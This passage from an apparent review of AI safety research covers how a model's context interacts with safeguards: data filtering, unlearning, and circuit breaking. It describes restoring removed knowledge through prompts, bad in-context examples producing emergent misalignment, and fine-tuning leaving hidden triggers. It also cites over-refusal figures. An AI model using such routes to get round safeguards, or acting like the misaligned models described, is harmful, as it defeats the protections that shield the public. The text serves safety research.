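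Qiu also wants published results to report how much text the model received, how far back its memory reached, how trustworthy and recent the material was, and how performance changed as developers put more work into the context. The last of these would be especially useful in a test for dangerous abilities, because a single score of 41% doesn't show whether more effort would help. If the score rises from 41% to 52% to 63% as testers add a manual and then solved cases, a reader has good reason to expect that users will push it higher. If the score barely changes across several kinds of help, that is better evidence of a real limit.

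Nobody has yet shown that these measures work in practice, and they would take a lot of work to apply in full. Ten skill files, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, so an organisation could realistically test only the ones it uses most. Inspecting stored context may also mean reading private notes. The records would exist only where someone chose to keep them, so there may be none for a person who runs downloaded weights at home with skill files from a stranger.

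## How context affects removed knowledge and trained conduct

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights by keeping out or later removing dangerous knowledge, and by training the model to behave well, for instance by refusing harmful requests. In-context learning can weaken both kinds of safeguard. A prompt can supply the missing knowledge, and a few bad examples can change how some models answer unrelated questions. But text in the context can also make a model safer, and a company that runs the model can check what users send it.

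### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the text and others on filtered text. Software searched each document for terms typical of the subject, and over 90% of documents passed. The strictest version dropped the rest. Another version used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones late in training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

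The team tested the models on relatively harmless questions about related biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. With 16 solved questions in the prompt, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one. As in GPT-3's general-knowledge tests, the solved questions could rarely have supplied the missing facts.

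O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining did. The training took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Good training text may be harder to get, since the test questions and documents the team used had cost their creators more than $200,000.

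Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured the effect as

slowdown = computing used / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

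For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to remove something it has learned. *ConceptGuard* (2026) explains that developers may need it because dangerous material often reaches a model through web text or other people's fine-tuning, where developers have little control over filtering. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject toward a random pattern while preserving its activity on other text.

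The effects of unlearning tend not to survive further training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU recovered the removed knowledge within 50 steps of fine-tuning, while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to restrict what models do.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, with L for the prediction error and η for the step size, the two kinds of step are:

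- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(filtered text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

The constant c sets the strength of the suppression. At about a billion weights, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical research text as well as an unfiltered model, while a model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The gap grew with model size. The suppressed model needed 3 times as many tokens as the filtered one at the smallest size and 20 times as many at the largest.

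Even 2.09 million tokens is far fewer than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, a score that may improve quickly as the model picks up the style of research papers. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer specialist questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how many tokens filtering can withstand.

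### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies in the context. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers but leaves the model able to recognise cats, size and stripes. A user can then define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove stripes and size, but the model would then get worse at zebras. In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X a question about the removed subject, then

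M′(definition + X) ≈ M(X)

A model never trained on the subject has the same weakness, so better unlearning would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Their argument is conceptual, but *Deep Ignorance* tests it experimentally.

O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without its summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them, which is unsurprising because the models still had most of their general training, including other biology.

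A different safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the summaries. It trains small additions to the weights so that text on the dangerous subject produces internal activity unlike what it produced before. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in front of them. Whether a safeguard removes a fact or the ability to use it therefore makes a large difference:

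| Model | Question alone | Question with the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | Correct | Correct |
| Lacks the fact but can read about it | Guesses | Correct |
| Cannot process the subject | Fails | Fails |

Unlearning can also make a model worse at using the removed facts when they appear in its prompt, even when its developer doesn't want that. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, taught two models facts about fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. When the team put the facts back in the prompt, every method left the models worse at using them. With Gemma-2B-IT, the loss ranged from 15.5% to 100%. In one test, the model treated with RMU had the answer in its prompt but produced only a repeated nonsense syllable.

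Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they have private or copyrighted material in mind. A company that must delete a customer's records from a model's weights may still want the model to read those records when the customer supplies them. To repair the damage, they added a third term to what the unlearning process minimises:

−a × (error on the facts to forget) + b × (error on other facts) + c × (difference from the original model's answers when the prompt contains the facts)

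With this term, average scores for using supplied facts rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, and the models still could not recall the facts unaided. The experiment shows a developer can remove a fact and separately choose whether the model can use it when someone supplies it. For dangerous subjects, a developer might leave the third term out.

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiments tested fine-tuning, not supplied documents. Their suppression step works like some of the unlearning methods that made models worse at using supplied facts. It might therefore have the same side effect, but that needs to be tested.

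### What the user has to supply

A filtered model can use a fact missing from its weights only if the fact is in its context, supplied by the user, a skill file or a web page that its search tool finds. This limits how much the model adds because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for the information with a model's help could usually search for it without the model.

The limit is weaker when a short text lets the model use a lot of what it already knows. A person who defines a tiger supplies one sentence, and the model adds what it knows about cats, size and stripes. Similarly, a model that can explain a technical paper helps someone who has the paper but doesn't understand it. How much a user must supply depends on how much related knowledge the filter left in the model.

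A model given a document may also be unable to carry out what it describes. O'Brien and colleagues' questions tested little more than reading, since non-experts could answer them easily with the summary. CL-bench required models to apply long, unfamiliar documents, and the best model completed less than a quarter of the tasks. A practical procedure would be at least as demanding, though stronger models will probably need less help. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large models might learn a subject filtered out of their training data from a few examples in the context, perhaps provided by a search tool. Their own models were far too small to test this.

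### Bad examples and answers to unrelated questions

Filtering training data seems less useful for controlling conduct than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that a scientific fact depends on precise information in a few documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests do not. Developers therefore rely heavily on training to shape conduct.

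Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can undermine its trained conduct more widely. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2025) showed that bad examples in the context can also produce this effect. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when instructions gave priority to the context.

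Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which part of the context matters. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports. In one version, the advice appeared as answers an assistant had given to users. In the other, the same words appeared as extracts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions on mostly unrelated subjects, such as what it would wish for. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if

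alignment < 30 and coherence ≥ 50

The second condition excludes answers that are merely garbled. Fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned when the advice was presented as documents. Presenting it as an assistant's answers raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for advice about money and 31.6 for advice about sports. The team repeated the test with ten different sets of advice on each subject, and the rate rose every time. It rose by about as much when they kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime.

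Other comparisons ruled out the question-and-answer layout as the cause. The model gave no misaligned answers when the prompt labelled the same exchanges as bad examples, but the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68% when the prompt presented the documents as behaviour to continue. Harmful content was necessary but not enough. The scoring probably understates the problem, because a person who checked 80 answers from the later experiments confirmed all 14 that the scoring model had flagged and found 20 more misaligned ones.

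A Bayesian reading would explain why eight examples can be enough. As an invented illustration, suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that it is continuing the words of a reckless adviser, and each bad answer is three times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternatives. Eight answers multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the probability to about 87%. Bad answers presented as extracts in a document would barely change the probability, because a careful assistant might also be asked to read bad advice. This account fits the results. It makes the effect a case of task recognition, in which the examples lead the model to write like a reckless adviser, a style it has already learned.

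The effect varies a lot between models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, of 10.9 points with reckless financial advice and 12.5 points with false beliefs. Liu and colleagues also tried other leading and open models, and several showed no gap. In a further test, they used a message from the business running the model to mark the harmful text as untrusted evidence. The person who checked a sample of those answers found none misaligned. A business that feeds documents and old conversations to a model could therefore take this simple precaution, though the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

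Large numbers of examples in the context can also weaken a model's refusals.

### When fine-tuning leaves a trigger for the context

Context can also bring out bad conduct that fine-tuning has put into the weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

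The researchers found a stronger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a code format. Some misalignment remained even in models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. A developer who tests only standard questions could therefore miss the problem, because the prompt that reveals it has to resemble the bad training data.

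Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this resemblance can be measured before the fine-tuning starts. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test prompt with its average activity on the bad training data:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful at greater distances, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, distance made no difference. Fine-tuning and prompting thus seem to produce bad conduct in different ways, and a test for one may not detect the other. But a persona prompt is not a set of examples, so it is still unclear whether distance would predict the effect Liu and colleagues found.

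### Rules and lessons that make models safer

The context can improve conduct as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, wrote a document with 107 safety rules in 21 categories and let Qwen3 models look up rules when they judged it necessary. The results for the model with 8 billion weights, in per cent, were:

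| Set-up | Safe responses on tests of harmful requests | Needless refusals on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 68.9 | 5.1 |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 |
| Rules to look up | 96.6 | 22.7 |
| Rules to look up, after further training | 99.0 | 4.3 |

A single sentence made the model much safer, and the rules made it even safer. Both also made it refuse more requests that only sounded dangerous. Models with 4 and 14 billion weights showed the same pattern. The method in the last row seems to solve this problem, but it needs access to the weights. The researchers used Qwen3-Guard both to reward good answers in training and to score the final tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that Qwen3-Guard scores highly.

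*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoSafe, a method for models that take both images and text. EchoSafe uses lessons from earlier cases instead of fixed rules. After the model handles a request, the software stores a short lesson about what made the request safe or unsafe. For example, if a user shows the model a kitchen worktop and asks what to do with the knife, the request is safe and the model should help. When a similar request arrives, the software adds the most relevant lessons to the prompt.

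To test for this kind of judgement, Zhang and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed as little as possible, such as evading tax and reducing it legally. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused, R, and the share of harmless requests answered, A:

score = 2RA / (R + A)

One model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for safety refused every request about illegal activity but answered only 3.1% of the harmless versions. Its score, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, was about 6. EchoSafe outperformed earlier defences on this benchmark without training. But as with a skill file, a mistake in a stored lesson could affect many later answers.

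### Screening, vetting and downloaded weights

A company that runs a model as a service can screen inputs and outputs for dangerous material. This works well alongside data filtering because if the weights lack the knowledge, a user has to put it in the prompt or have the model search for it, and the company can see both. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives a screening system more text to examine.

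Screening also has limits. Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around existing screens. Shumailov and colleagues add that whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, so no filter will catch everything. A malicious user can even learn from a refusal which information is worth looking for elsewhere.

Companies can also vary access by user. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Rathi and Radford suggest varying the weights themselves, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered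 one on the removed material, which would cost much less than training a new model from scratch.

In-context learning offers a cheaper way to get the same result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive research. The model's ability to use supplied facts would then be an advantage, because a vetted vaccine researcher could get help with papers the model never saw in training.

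Most of these protections depend on the company's control of the service. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screens, the safety rules or the check on who they are:

| Safeguard | What remains after download |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | The gap in knowledge, until someone fills it by fine-tuning or through the context |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | The change to the weights, which fine-tuning can often undo quickly |
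| Trained refusals | The training, which fine-tuning can undo and examples can weaken |
| Safety rules and stored lessons | Only what the user chooses to keep in the context |
| Screening of inputs and outputs | Nothing, unless the user runs it |
| Vetting of users | Nothing, once anyone can download the weights |

Data filtering is therefore the most durable of these safeguards for downloadable models. Its main weakness is that the model can still use relevant passages supplied to it. Circuit breaking can prevent this, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text weakened that protection. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the removed subject and also gave them the relevant passages, every defence they tested failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.
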